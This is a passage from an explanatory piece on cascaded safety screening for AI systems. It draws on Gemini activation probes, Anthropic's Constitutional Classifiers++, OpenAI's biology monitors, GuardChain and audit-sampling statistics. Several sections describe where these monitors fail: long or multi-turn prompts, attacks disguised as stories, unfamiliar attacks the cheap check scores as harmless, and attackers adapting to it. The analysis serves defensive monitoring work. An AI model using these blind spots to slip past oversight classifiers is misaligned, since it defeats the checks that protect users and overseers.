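sensitivity of the cascade = cheap check's sensitivity × share of those items that the deep check confirms

If the cheap check catches 80 of every 100 harmful items and the deep check confirms 95% of those, the two in sequence catch 76. Of the 24 they miss, 20 never reached the deep check, so a perfect deep check would catch only four more.

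The table compares four arrangements. The deep check has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. In the third row, the platform lowers the cheap check's threshold until it flags 98 of the 100 harmful items and 20% of the harmless ones. In the last row, the platform keeps the usual threshold but removes the 45 highest-scoring items without review, 40 of which are harmful.

| Arrangement | Deep checks | Cost | Harmful items stopped, of 100 | Harmless items stopped |
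|---|---|---|---|---|
| deep check on everything | 10,000 | $10,000 | 95 | 99 |
| confirmation cascade | 575 | $585 | 76 | 5 |
| confirmation cascade, lower threshold | 2,078 | $2,088 | 93 | 20 |
| two-threshold cascade | 530 | $540 | 78 | 10 |

Lowering the threshold quadruples the cheap check's false alarms, from 495 to 1,980, but the deep check dismisses nearly all of them. A first stage needs high sensitivity but can have poor specificity, because its misses are final and each false alarm costs $1. Stopping each additional harmful item still takes about 88 extra reviews.

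Adding an upper threshold saves only 45 deep checks, because few items score very high when harm is rare. Its main advantage is that the platform can remove the worst items immediately, but it also removes five harmless items without anyone looking at them.

These figures hold only if the deep check is as accurate on escalated items as on others. It will probably be less accurate on escalated items, because the two checks often flag the same harmless items.

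### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a two-threshold cascade on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their cheap check was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model for a verdict.

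The cascade has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- if the probe's score is τ₁ or lower, treat the prompt as harmless
- if the score is τ₂ or higher, treat it as an attack
- if the score lies between them, ask a Gemini model to decide

The team used a weighted error rate that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had an error of 2.04%, and the team's chosen probe alone had 2.64%. Deferring about 8% of prompts to Flash brought the error below both, and the team estimates that deferral can beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. Deferring many more prompts made the results worse, which suggests that the probe was right about some prompts that Flash got wrong.

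By the cost formula, deferring 8% of prompts should cost about one-twelfth as much as running Flash on all of them, not one-fiftieth. The 8% and one-fiftieth figures are compatible if the deferred prompts were shorter than average, which is plausible because one set of test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and would account for most of the cost. The two figures may also describe different threshold settings.

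The error bars are wide, and Kramár and colleagues warn against reading much into how the methods rank. They also plotted the cascade's results on the test data for many settings, so the best result is probably partly due to luck. The study is good evidence that the cascade is about as accurate as Flash and far cheaper, but weak evidence that it is more accurate.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. The team trained most of its probes on short prompts because training on long ones required 22 times the resources. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole text then missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, since a few harmful lines barely change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The chosen probe uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, and it missed only 3%. Other designs that relied on maximum scores flagged too many ordinary long prompts, as many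 as 82% for one design.

A cascade can't catch the attacks that the averaging probe misses if the probe gives them very low scores, because those prompts would never reach Flash. The low weighted error also obscures many misses of other kinds. The chosen probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several messages and 42% of those disguised as stories by a language model, compared with 14% and 21% for Flash. Google has since put probes into Gemini products, but Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence.

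### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Unless the cheap check uses very little compute, it can account for most of the compute in the sequence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran into this problem while building filters against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier system judged the user's request and the model's answer separately. Its replacement, an "exchange classifier", reads them together, which made it harder to evade but required 50% more compute.

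To cut costs, the team first ran a smaller classifier, which cost about a third as much as the larger one, and escalated about 10% of traffic to the larger one. If the larger classifier costs one unit per exchange, this cascade costs 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. The cascade therefore only about halved the cost. The rest of the total 5.4-fold reduction came from a newer model and more efficient software.

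The final version replaced the small classifier with a probe and escalated 5.5% of traffic. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives 0.055 units, about an eighth of the previous amount, which matches the reduction the team reports. Most of the saving came from no longer running the small classifier, and the rest came from escalating fewer exchanges.

| System | Cost relative to the earlier system | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
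|---|---|---|---|---|
| earlier system | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The counts are too small to rank the three newer systems. At the rate for two classifiers in sequence, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one isn't evidence of improvement. The three newer systems combined had fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the earlier one, which is better evidence that reading whole exchanges helps. Expert testers outside the main programme found attacks on the two-classifier system that worked across all the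 questions, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic built the final version to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured its refusal rate in December 2025 by running it in the background on real traffic. The paper compares the resulting 0.05% with the 0.38% published for the original system in 2025. But the team's own version of that earlier system refused only 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement is much smaller. Both rates count all flagged requests, whether harmful or harmless. The final version would therefore wrongly block at most 1 in 2,000 requests, but the rates don't show how many refusals were correct.

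Unlike a plain confirmation cascade, this system usefully keeps the first check's score in the final decision. When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, the larger classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with the small classifier's, and combining the probe with the larger classifier let through the fewest attacks. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for that test using the same exchanges, which makes the result look better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did, but this matters less when a flag only leads to another check.

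### OpenAI's two tiers for biology

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a two-stage monitor for biological threats. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation is about biology, and a reasoning model then checks whether the content is dangerous. The monitor scans users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers in all traffic to GPT-5's reasoning models.

A student's question about cell division should trigger the first tier and pass the second, and both verdicts would be right. A high rate of disagreement between the tiers shows that people ask many harmless biology questions, not that either tier is faulty.

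In tests, the topic classifier caught 96% of biology conversations with 74% precision, and the reasoning model caught 84% of dangerous content with 65% precision. OpenAI deliberately favoured sensitivity over precision in both. Multiplying the two sensitivities gives a rough estimate that the whole monitor catches about 80% of dangerous content. The estimate is rough because the 96% covers biology of every kind, and dangerous requests may be easier or harder to recognise as biology than harmless ones. The 84% also comes from an intentionally hard test that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed.

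The monitor stops dangerous content only if both its tiers flag it, so their sensitivities multiply. The monitor also backs up the model's training to refuse. Either refusal or the monitor can stop a dangerous answer alone, so their *miss rates* multiply. GPT-5's reasoning model gave unsafe answers to about 8% of hard prompts from expert testers. If the monitor missed 20% of those answers, unsafe answers would get through on about 1.6% of the prompts.

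OpenAI has some direct evidence on the relevant miss rate, which is the rate for answers that have already got past the model's refusals. Outside testers submitted 277 successful jailbreaks of the model, using six methods. OpenAI examined ten examples of each method and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, while the other two weren't harmful. That is encouraging, but ten examples of one method provide much less evidence than ten independent tests. The UK AI Security Institute also found a jailbreak that evaded every layer, and OpenAI said it was patching it.

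OpenAI kept the two tiers for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but widened the first, which now runs two kinds of topic classifier and escalates a conversation if either flags it. One of them reads the model's activations, as a probe does. Escalating on either flag raises both sensitivity and false alarms, which is a sensible tradeoff in a first stage. For higher-risk uses, a separate set of activation classifiers monitors each answer as the model writes it. If they detect signs of harm, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it, so a false alarm causes a short delay instead of a refusal.

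### When the cheap check is confidently wrong

Both designs depend on the cheap check giving harmful items at least a middling score. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when harmful items score lower. Their system, GuardChain, passes each prompt through three stages: a pattern match, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, and a small neural language model, Mamba-130M. The middle stage scores each prompt from 0 to 1 and escalates those that score between 0.35 and 0.65.

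The team argues that the stages complement each other because a word-frequency classifier and Mamba-130M fail on different prompts. Only 23% of their errors overlapped on attacks from familiar sources. But each misclassified only about 4% of the 5,924 test prompts, so they would have shared about ten errors if their errors were independent. An overlap of 23% means they shared at least 50. Each classifier is right on most of the prompts the other gets wrong, but far less often than it would be if their errors were independent.

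Escalation made little difference on familiar attacks because the word-frequency classifier was confident about nearly every prompt and passed only 1.9% to Mamba-130M. The team then tested the system on 3,196 attacks from sources excluded from the classifier's training data. Many of these attacks used words that the classifier had not learned to associate with harm, so it cleared them with high confidence.

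Majhi and colleagues report that 2,307 of the unfamiliar attacks (72%) skipped Mamba-130M for this reason. But they also say the full system recovered 397 of those by escalating them, so the share that was never escalated can't be much above 60%. Either way, the full system caught only about 40% of the unfamiliar attacks, while Mamba-130M caught 97.5% when it saw all of them. However, Mamba-130M also wrongly flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts in the same test.

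Widening the middle band from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65 raised the F1 score on unfamiliar attacks from 0.48 to 0.57. On familiar attacks, including ones disguised with odd spellings, the score changed by no more than 0.002. Someone who set the band using familiar attacks would therefore have chosen the narrower one, which uses less compute, and missed the improvement on unfamiliar attacks.

GuardChain's pattern match shows the danger of letting a crude check make final decisions. It settled about 18% of familiar prompts by itself and cut the average delay from 49 to 32 milliseconds, but the F1 score fell from 0.97 with the word-frequency classifier alone to 0.91 with the pattern match in front of it. Sending those prompts on for confirmation would have reduced the speed gain but probably avoided most of the drop in F1.

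### Which disagreements leave a record

A confirmation cascade records the example platform's 495 false alarms but not its 20 misses. The platform can learn from that record which kinds of item trigger false alarms and how precise the cheap check is at each score.

A two-threshold cascade hides those 20 and the five harmless items that it removes immediately. Unless the owners of the removed items appeal, the platform has no reason to suspect a mistake. The platform's estimate of the cheap check's precision covers only the middle band, where that check was least certain.

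Such records can be lopsided. By Anthropic's figures, the probe escalates about 5,500 of every 100,000 exchanges, and the system refuses about 50. The log therefore has about 5,450 exchanges that the probe flagged but the combined score cleared, and no second score for the other 94,500.

The escalated items provide some evidence about the items below the lower threshold. If 5% of the items just above it turn out to be harmful, the items just below are probably similar, and the threshold is too high. If almost none are harmful, lowering it would catch few additional harmful items. This works for misses that score close to the threshold, but not for GuardChain's unfamiliar attacks, many of which scored well below it. Finding those requires a random audit of cleared items.

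Layers that can each block an item hide a different kind of failure, in which one layer stops working but another still blocks what it misses. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case from this autumn. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested several versions of OpenAI's model on requests for help with evading biological screening. Every version with full safeguards refused. An early version that OpenAI supplied with the outside classifiers switched off rarely refused, although earlier models had refused under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request in the test.

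## How should a limited budget for deep review be divided?

A random audit of cleared items takes reviewers away from flagged ones, where they would find far more harm. Suppose the example platform can run 600 deep checks on its 10,000 items and, as before, the deep check is always right. About one in seven flagged items is harmful, compared with one in 471 cleared items, so reviewing a flagged item is about 66 times as likely to find harm.

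How to divide the 600 reviews depends on whether the platform wants to remove as many harmful items as possible, estimate the base rate, or discover kinds of harm that nobody has thought to look for. If it only cared about removal, it would review all 575 flagged items, with 25 reviews to spare. It would remove 80 harmful items and learn almost nothing about the other 20.

### Verification bias

Medicine has the same problem, because doctors rarely order a biopsy for someone whose screening test was normal. Researchers call the resulting distortion *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer and 100 of the scans look abnormal. Of those 100 people, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40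 have a biopsy, which finds disease in five.

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, so its sensitivity seems to be 91% and its specificity 58%. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that scales each group up to its full size. If 50 of 75 people with abnormal scans are ill, then about 67 of all 100 should be. If five of 40 people with normal scans are ill, then 50 of all 400 should be. The corrected sensitivity is 67 / (67 + 50), or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 91%. The errors are usually in these directions. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, notes that leaving out unverified people makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

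The correction requires some biopsies of people with normal scans. Similarly, a platform that reviews only flagged items can't estimate sensitivity, because it has no sample of cleared items to scale up. Even if it reviews some cleared items, the estimate can depend on one or two cases. In the cancer example, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two missed cases, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if none.

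Cronin and Vickers found this weakness in published work. A study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases, but one missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. Cronin and Vickers also ran simulations of a screening study with 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the decisive test. The estimate of how well the screening test ranked people was about as precise as one from 100 people who all had both tests.

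The correction also assumes that only the cheap check's result affects which items get the deep check. Suppose the platform reviews 40 cleared items because users complained about them, and finds that four are harmful. Scaling up from this sample would give an estimate of 942 missed items instead of 20, because users complain more about harmful items. Precision is easier to estimate because a random sample of flagged items is enough. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the estimate stays unbiased when selection for review depends only on the cheap check's result.

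### Neyman allocation

To estimate the base rate, the platform needs reviews in both groups. The standard rule for dividing them, *Neyman allocation*, is named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman:

reviews in a group ∝ number of items in the group × standard deviation within the group

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". For a yes-or-no verdict, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the harmful share of the group. It is largest when half the items are harmful and zero when all or none are, in which case one review would give the verdict for the whole group.

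| Group | Items | Harmful share | Standard deviation | Items × standard deviation | Reviews, of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 575 | 13.9% | 0.346 | 199 | 189 |
| Cleared | 9,425 | 0.21% | 0.046 | 434 | 411 |

About 69% of the reviews go to cleared items, although nearly all of those are harmless. There are 16 times as many cleared items as flagged ones, so a small error in estimating how many of them are harmful has a large effect on the total.

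The platform must then weight the results, because it has reviewed a third of the flagged items but only one in 23 of the cleared ones. Each harmful item that reviewers find counts as 1 divided by its chance of review:

estimated harmful items = sum of (1 / chance of review) over the harmful items found

Suppose reviewers find 26 harmful items among the 189 flagged ones and one among the 411 cleared ones. Each harmful flagged item stands for about 3.04 items and the harmful cleared item stands for about 22.9, so the estimate is 79 + 23 = 102 harmful items, or 1.02%. Without these weights, the platform would report 27 out of 600, or 4.5%.

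The weighted estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages to the true 1% over many possible samples. But in about four in ten samples, the 411 cleared items would include no harmful ones, and the estimate would be too low, at 0.8%. The estimated sensitivity would then be 100%, as in the cervical cancer study.

The next table compares Neyman allocation with other ways of dividing the 600 reviews. The standard error is the typical gap between the estimate and the true value.

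| Rule | Flagged items reviewed | Cleared items reviewed | Harmful items found, on average | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged items first | 575 | 25 | 80 | 0.87 |
| In proportion to the chance of harm | 480 | 120 | 67 | 0.41 |
| Equal numbers | 300 | 300 | 42 | 0.28 |
| Neyman allocation | 189 | 411 | 27 | 0.26 |
| Simple random sample | about 35 | about 565 | 6 | 0.41 |

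A simple random sample would need about 1,480 reviews to reach a standard error of 0.26 points. The exact division matters less, since equal numbers do almost as well as Neyman allocation and find 15 more harmful items. That is reassuring, because the platform doesn't know the standard deviations and has to guess them from a small pilot or last month's results. It should never guess zero for cleared items, because the formula would then assign them no reviews and the platform would never find out that the guess was wrong.

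For estimation, sampling in proportion to the chance of harm is no better here than a simple random sample. It selects too few cleared items for review, so each miss found among them counts as nearly 79 items in the estimate.

When the cheap check scores each item separately, the platform can treat each item as its own group. Each item's chance of review should then be proportional to the square root of its variance, as *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) explains.

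Pinterest has used weighted samples of this general kind every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that goes to forbidden content. An item's weight in the draw is its number of views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant. The constant gives every item some chance of selection, and an item without a score gets the day's median score. A language model labels the sampled items, and Pinterest then divides each item's contribution to the estimate by its chance of selection.

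Pinterest's risk scores come from its enforcement models, but they affect only which items are sampled and are never used as labels. Worse scores therefore make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Pinterest normally weights by the score rather than its square root. Weighting this way would gain little if the scores were accurate probabilities of a violation, for the same reason as on the example platform. But scores from enforcement models may not be accurate probabilities, and Dobi and colleagues recommend trying different settings for each policy.

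### When the audit finds nothing

Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen cleared items and find no harm. If a share *p* of cleared items were harmful, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on *p* of about 1%. More generally, if *n* random reviews find no harm, the limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

Even if an audit of 300 cleared items finds nothing harmful, the cheap check could still be missing as many as 94 harmful items, or 1% of the 9,425 it cleared. That is more than the 80 it catches, so its sensitivity could be as low as 46%. With 20 harmful items among the cleared ones, 300 reviews would find none of them about half the time. The platform would need about 1,300 reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

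If the audit does find something, someone should recheck it before the platform multiplies it by 31, because deep checks raise false alarms too.

### Correcting cheap ratings with deep ones

The cheap check can help decide where reviewers look, and its ratings can also be part of the estimate. Statisticians call this second use *prediction-powered inference*. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combined it with separate sampling of different groups. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues worked out how much deep checking to buy and which items to spend it on.

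Their estimator starts with the cheap rating of every item, *G*. The deep check rates some of the items, each with a known probability *π*, and its rating is *H*. Each item then contributes one of two values:

- *G*, if the deep check did not rate it
- *G* + (*H* − *G*) / *π*, if the deep check did

The estimate is the average of these contributions. Suppose a harmful item (*H* = 1) has a cheap rating of 0.14 and a one-in-three chance of review. It contributes 0.14 if it isn't reviewed and 0.14 + 0.86 × 3 = 2.72 if it is, so its expected contribution is (2 × 0.14 + 2.72) / 3 = 1, which equals *H*. This holds for any cheap rating, so a bad cheap check makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

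The next step is to choose *π*. The simplest policy uses the same *π* for every item. Let *V* be the variance of the deep ratings and *D* the average squared disagreement, (*H* − *G*)². With *T* items, the expected squared error of the estimate is (*V* − *D* + *D*/*π*) / *T*. A higher *π* reduces the error per item, but each item then costs more, so the budget covers fewer items. The best balance is:

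*π* = √( (cheap cost / deep cost) × *D* / (*V* − *D*) )

If *D* is nearly as large as *V*, or larger, the cheap ratings add more noise than information, so it is best to ignore them and spend the whole budget on deep checks.

The example platform's raw flags fail this test. If a flag counts as 1 and a clearance as 0, the checks disagree on 515 of 10,000 items, so *D* is 0.0515, while *V* is only 0.0099. The platform can fix this by *calibrating* the cheap check, or replacing each rating with the share of items with that rating that are really harmful. Flagged items then get a rating of 0.139 and cleared ones 0.002, and *D* falls to 0.0089. With a cheap check at 0.1 cents and a deep check at $1, the formula gives a review rate of about 9%. For $600, this lowers the standard error only slightly, from 0.41 points with a simple random sample to 0.39, because even the calibrated ratings explain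 only about a tenth of the variance in the deep ones.

The active policy does better because it varies *π* between items. Let *u* be the expected squared disagreement for items of a given kind. These items add *u*/*π* to the error, so a slight increase in *π* reduces the error by *u*/*π*² per unit of extra review. If this reduction were larger for one kind of item than for another, moving reviews to the first kind would lower the total error. At the optimum, the reduction is therefore the same for every kind, so *π* must be proportional to √*u*. Angelopoulos and colleagues cap *π* at 1, so the most doubtful items always get the deep check.

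This is Neyman's rule again once the ratings are calibrated. If an item has a rating of *g* and that is its true chance of being harmful, the squared disagreement is (1 − *g*)² with probability *g* and *g*² with probability 1 − *g*. The average is:

*u* = *g*(1 − *g*)² + (1 − *g*)*g*² = *g*(1 − *g*)

That is the variance of a yes-or-no verdict, so √*u* is the standard deviation in Neyman's formula. On the example platform, the active policy reviews 34% of flagged items and 4.6% of cleared ones, so 69% of reviews again go to cleared items. Its standard error for $600 is also 0.26 points. With uncalibrated flags, the same square-root rule would send only 45% of reviews to cleared items.

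### How much the active policy saved

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their policies on existing datasets. In the main test, they estimated how often GPT-4 gave a better answer than Claude 2.1. The deep rating was the majority verdict of ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap rating came from a much smaller model trained to predict that verdict. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, the active policy needed about 40% of the budget that deep ratings alone would have needed. The savings were larger when they required more precision.

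This case was favourable because the team could set the policy's parameters using comparisons between other models, and because both raters were language models. The improvement was smaller when the team had to use 200 deep ratings to learn the parameters first. An error of five points is also acceptable when estimating a win rate but too large to be useful when estimating a base rate of 1%.

The advantage shrinks or disappears under several conditions:

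- The cheap rater is poor. On a set of machine-written summaries, gains were small even when the policy knew exactly where the cheap rater was wrong.
- The cheap rater is about equally uncertain about every item. On a question-answering set with human labels, the active policy did little better than a fixed random rate.
- The cheap check costs nearly as much as the deep one, so cheap ratings use up the budget.
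- The estimates of *u* are bad. On several datasets, a policy that knew the true disagreements did far better than one that relied on the cheap rater's own confidence.

Bad estimates of *u* are the biggest danger for safety screening. If a check scores a new kind of attack as almost certainly harmless, the estimate of *u* will be close to zero, and the policy will almost never select the attack for review. The weighted estimate remains unbiased as long as *π* is above zero, but a single attack found with a *π* of 0.001 would count as 1,000 items. A minimum review rate for every item, like Pinterest's constant, limits this problem.

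### How many deep labels to buy

A similar square-root rule appears in an appendix to *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which uses a small set of deep labels to calibrate a cheap language-model judge. It answers a different question from Neyman's rule: how many deep labels to buy for each cheap score, and not which items to label. The total variance has two parts, one that shrinks with the number of cheap scores *n* and one that shrinks with the number of deep labels *m*:

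variance = *A*/*n* + *C*/*m*

Here, *A* reflects the variation among items and *C* the uncertainty in the calibration. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when:

*m*/*n* = √(cheap cost / deep cost) × √(*C*/*A*)

This has the same form as the fixed random rate of Angelopoulos and colleagues, with *D* in place of *C* and *V* − *D* in place of *A*. It also gives a check on spending, since at the optimum the share of the budget spent on deep labels equals the share of the variance that comes from calibration.

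In an example by Landesberg and Narayan, the judge cost about one-sixteenth as much as GPT-5, the deep check. With 1,000 cheap scores and 50 deep labels, calibration caused about 90% of the variance, but deep labels took only about 44% of the spending. The rule recommends deep labels for 17% of items instead of 5%. The same budget would then buy about 490 cheap scores and 83 deep labels, reducing the variance by about a quarter. Landesberg and Narayan used 5% because it was cheap and already ranked the models well.

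The rule makes little difference on the example platform, where cheap checks on all 10,000 items cost only $10. The important choice there is which items get the 600 reviews. The operator would still benefit from the method's test of whether an old calibration holds in a new setting. The test uses a fresh sample of deep labels to check whether the calibrated scores are right on average. In the experiments, it correctly rejected the calibration for a model instructed to confuse and mislead users. The judge had overrated that model's answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

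Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels for this test. That may be enough for average quality scores but is far too few for rare harm, since 200 random items from the platform would contain about two harmful ones. Calibration also goes out of date when the base rate changes. In one of their experiments, where 51% of the test cases were positive, calibrating on a set with 30% positives put the estimate off by 14 points, while the Rogan–Gladen correction remained nearly unbiased. A platform that suspects a surge in harm should draw new deep labels before relying on last month's calibration.

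### Searching for unknown kinds of harm

Neither removal nor estimation is a good guide to where an unfamiliar harm might be. The cheap check's scores are little help in finding it, because nobody designed the check to recognise it. A random sample of cleared items gives every such harm some chance of discovery. If 20 cleared items share a new kind of harm, 100 random reviews have a 19% chance of including at least one. If all 20 are among 500 items in one language and the platform directs the 100 reviews there, the chance rises to 99%. Unlike random reviews, directed ones need a good guess about where to look, such as a language the check handles badly or a new file format.

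Tax authorities have long balanced these aims. The IRS, the American tax agency, mostly audits suspicious returns but also audits a random sample, which it uses to estimate unpaid tax, find new kinds of non-compliance and train its risk model. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used past random audits to simulate ways of combining the two. In each simulated year, an algorithm chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns.

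| How the algorithm chose returns | Tax recovered | Bias in estimated average underpayment | Spread of the estimate across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Mostly highest, some random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Known chances that favour risky returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Random only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The design with known chances lost only 5% of the revenue and removed almost all the bias. But its estimates varied so much that, in a single year, they would often be further from the truth than the biased ones. Averaging over several years reduces this variation but not a persistent bias.

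Random selection is also much less wasteful in tax auditing than in content screening. Nearly half of the random audits found at least $200 of unpaid tax, and random selection recovered 29% as much as the most profitable method. On the example platform, a random sample would find six harmful items, while reviewing the flagged items would find 80, so the platform has a stronger reason than a tax agency to keep the share of reviews it assigns at random small.

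### A split for all three aims

For a single batch of 10,000 items, an even split of the deep-review budget between flagged and cleared items is reasonable. The scores help with the flagged half because 40 of the 45 highest-scoring items are harmful.

| Items | Reviews | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The 45 highest-scoring flagged items | 45 | removal |
| A random sample of the other 530 flagged items | 255 | removal and estimation |
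| A random sample of all cleared items | 200 | estimation and discovery |
| A random sample of cleared items from groups where the check is least tested | 100 | discovery |

This split finds about 60 harmful items, more than twice as many as Neyman allocation. If the less-tested groups contain 1,000 items, the standard error is about 0.3 points, or less if the misses are concentrated there. All 600 reviews can count towards the estimate, as long as the platform records each item's chance of selection. However, about 20 harmful items stay up among the flagged items that nobody reviews. If the harm is severe, a slightly better estimate doesn't justify leaving them up, and the platform should review more of the flagged items.

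Most platforms receive a new batch every week, which makes the choice easier. They can pool the results of random audits over time, but a harmful item does damage for as long as it stays up. A platform could therefore review 500 flagged and 100 cleared items a week, with 30 of the 100 drawn from a different less-tested group each week. It would remove about 75 harmful items a week instead of 60, and after four weeks it would know the average base rate to within about a quarter of a point. The 100 random reviews may also deter some people from designing items to pass the cheap check, so the platform shouldn't drop them even if they find nothing for a few months.

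## What changes when people design items to pass the cheap check?

Suppose the example platform's flags fall from 575 to about 515, and reviewers confirm only 20 of them as harmful instead of 80. Attackers may have learned what the cheap check detects, cutting its sensitivity from 80% to 20% while 100 harmful items still arrive. Or most attackers may have given up, so that only 25 harmful items arrive and the check still catches 80% of them.

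| | Before | Attackers adapt | Harm really falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Sensitivity of the cheap check | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Flags | 575 | 515 | 519 |
| Harmful items among the flags | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful items among the cleared items | 20 | 80 | 5 |
| Harmful items expected in 500 random audits of cleared items | 1.1 | 4.2 | 0.3 |

The platform's records look almost the same in the last two columns. They differ by only four flags, and chance alone changes the number of false alarms by about 20 from one batch to the next. Reviewing every flag wouldn't tell the two cases apart, because reviewers would confirm 20 harmful items in both. The usual correction for the check's errors wouldn't either, because it requires the current sensitivity. An operator who still assumed a sensitivity of 80% would estimate 25 harmful items in both cases.

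Within the screening system, only a random audit of cleared items can show whether attackers have adapted or harm has fallen. If an audit of 500 items includes two or more harmful ones, adaptation is the better explanation, since this would happen about 93% of the time if attackers had adapted and less than 3% of the time if harm had fallen. A single audit of 100 items is too small to settle the question, because even with 80 harmful items getting through, it would include none of them about 43% of the time.

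These figures assume that the deep check is always right. With a specificity of 99%, it would add about five false alarms in either case, so someone would have to recheck each finding. The audit fails if the new items also get past the deep check.

### Checks as moves in a game

Spammers learned to fool the first statistical spam filters, developers updated the filters, and spammers changed their messages again. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) points out that methods for data that drift over time don't cover this case, because the data change in response to the filter. The paper therefore models filtering as a game. The adversary gains something whenever a malicious item passes and loses something with every change to it. It looks for the changes that get the item through with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain, so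 a spammer won't edit an advert so heavily that it no longer sells the product.

The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulation assumed a spammer who knew exactly how the filter worked and could make up to 20 small changes to each message.

| Filter | Spam | Spam missed, of 481 | Legitimate messages blocked, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|---|
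| ordinary | unaltered | 94 | 2 |
| ordinary | altered | 481 | 2 |
| one that expects alterations | altered | 93 | 0 |

When spammers disguised their messages to pass the ordinary filter, its flags fell from 389 to 2, even though they were still sending spam. The second filter considered whether each message could be disguised spam. It also blocked fewer legitimate messages, because spammers who disguise everything rarely send a message that looks like ordinary spam, so one that looks slightly like ordinary spam is probably legitimate.

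The 93 is optimistic because the second filter was given the spammer's possible changes and their costs, while the spammer assumed it faced the ordinary filter. Under different rules for the changes, the second filter still missed 164 spam messages, compared with 408 for the ordinary one. Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and filter keep adapting to each other. They never reached a stable state, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels as clues went out of date and became useful again.

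*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a check whose designer plans for how people will respond to it. One player, Jury, commits to a classifier. The other, Contestant, sees the classifier and can change its own features, at some loss to itself, before Jury classifies it. Jury wants to classify Contestant correctly by its original features.

Suppose a check flags items with a risk score of 0.5 or more, and authors are willing to lower a score by up to 0.2 to pass. Items that start between 0.5 and 0.7 will pass. If the platform moves the threshold to 0.3, an item can pass only if it started below 0.5, so the check separates the same items as it would if no one had lowered their scores. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) derives a shift of this kind for classifiers that add up weighted features. But honest authors whose items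 score between 0.3 and 0.5 must now change them too, or accept a flag. Many won't know they need to, so the shift would cause more false alarms in safety screening.

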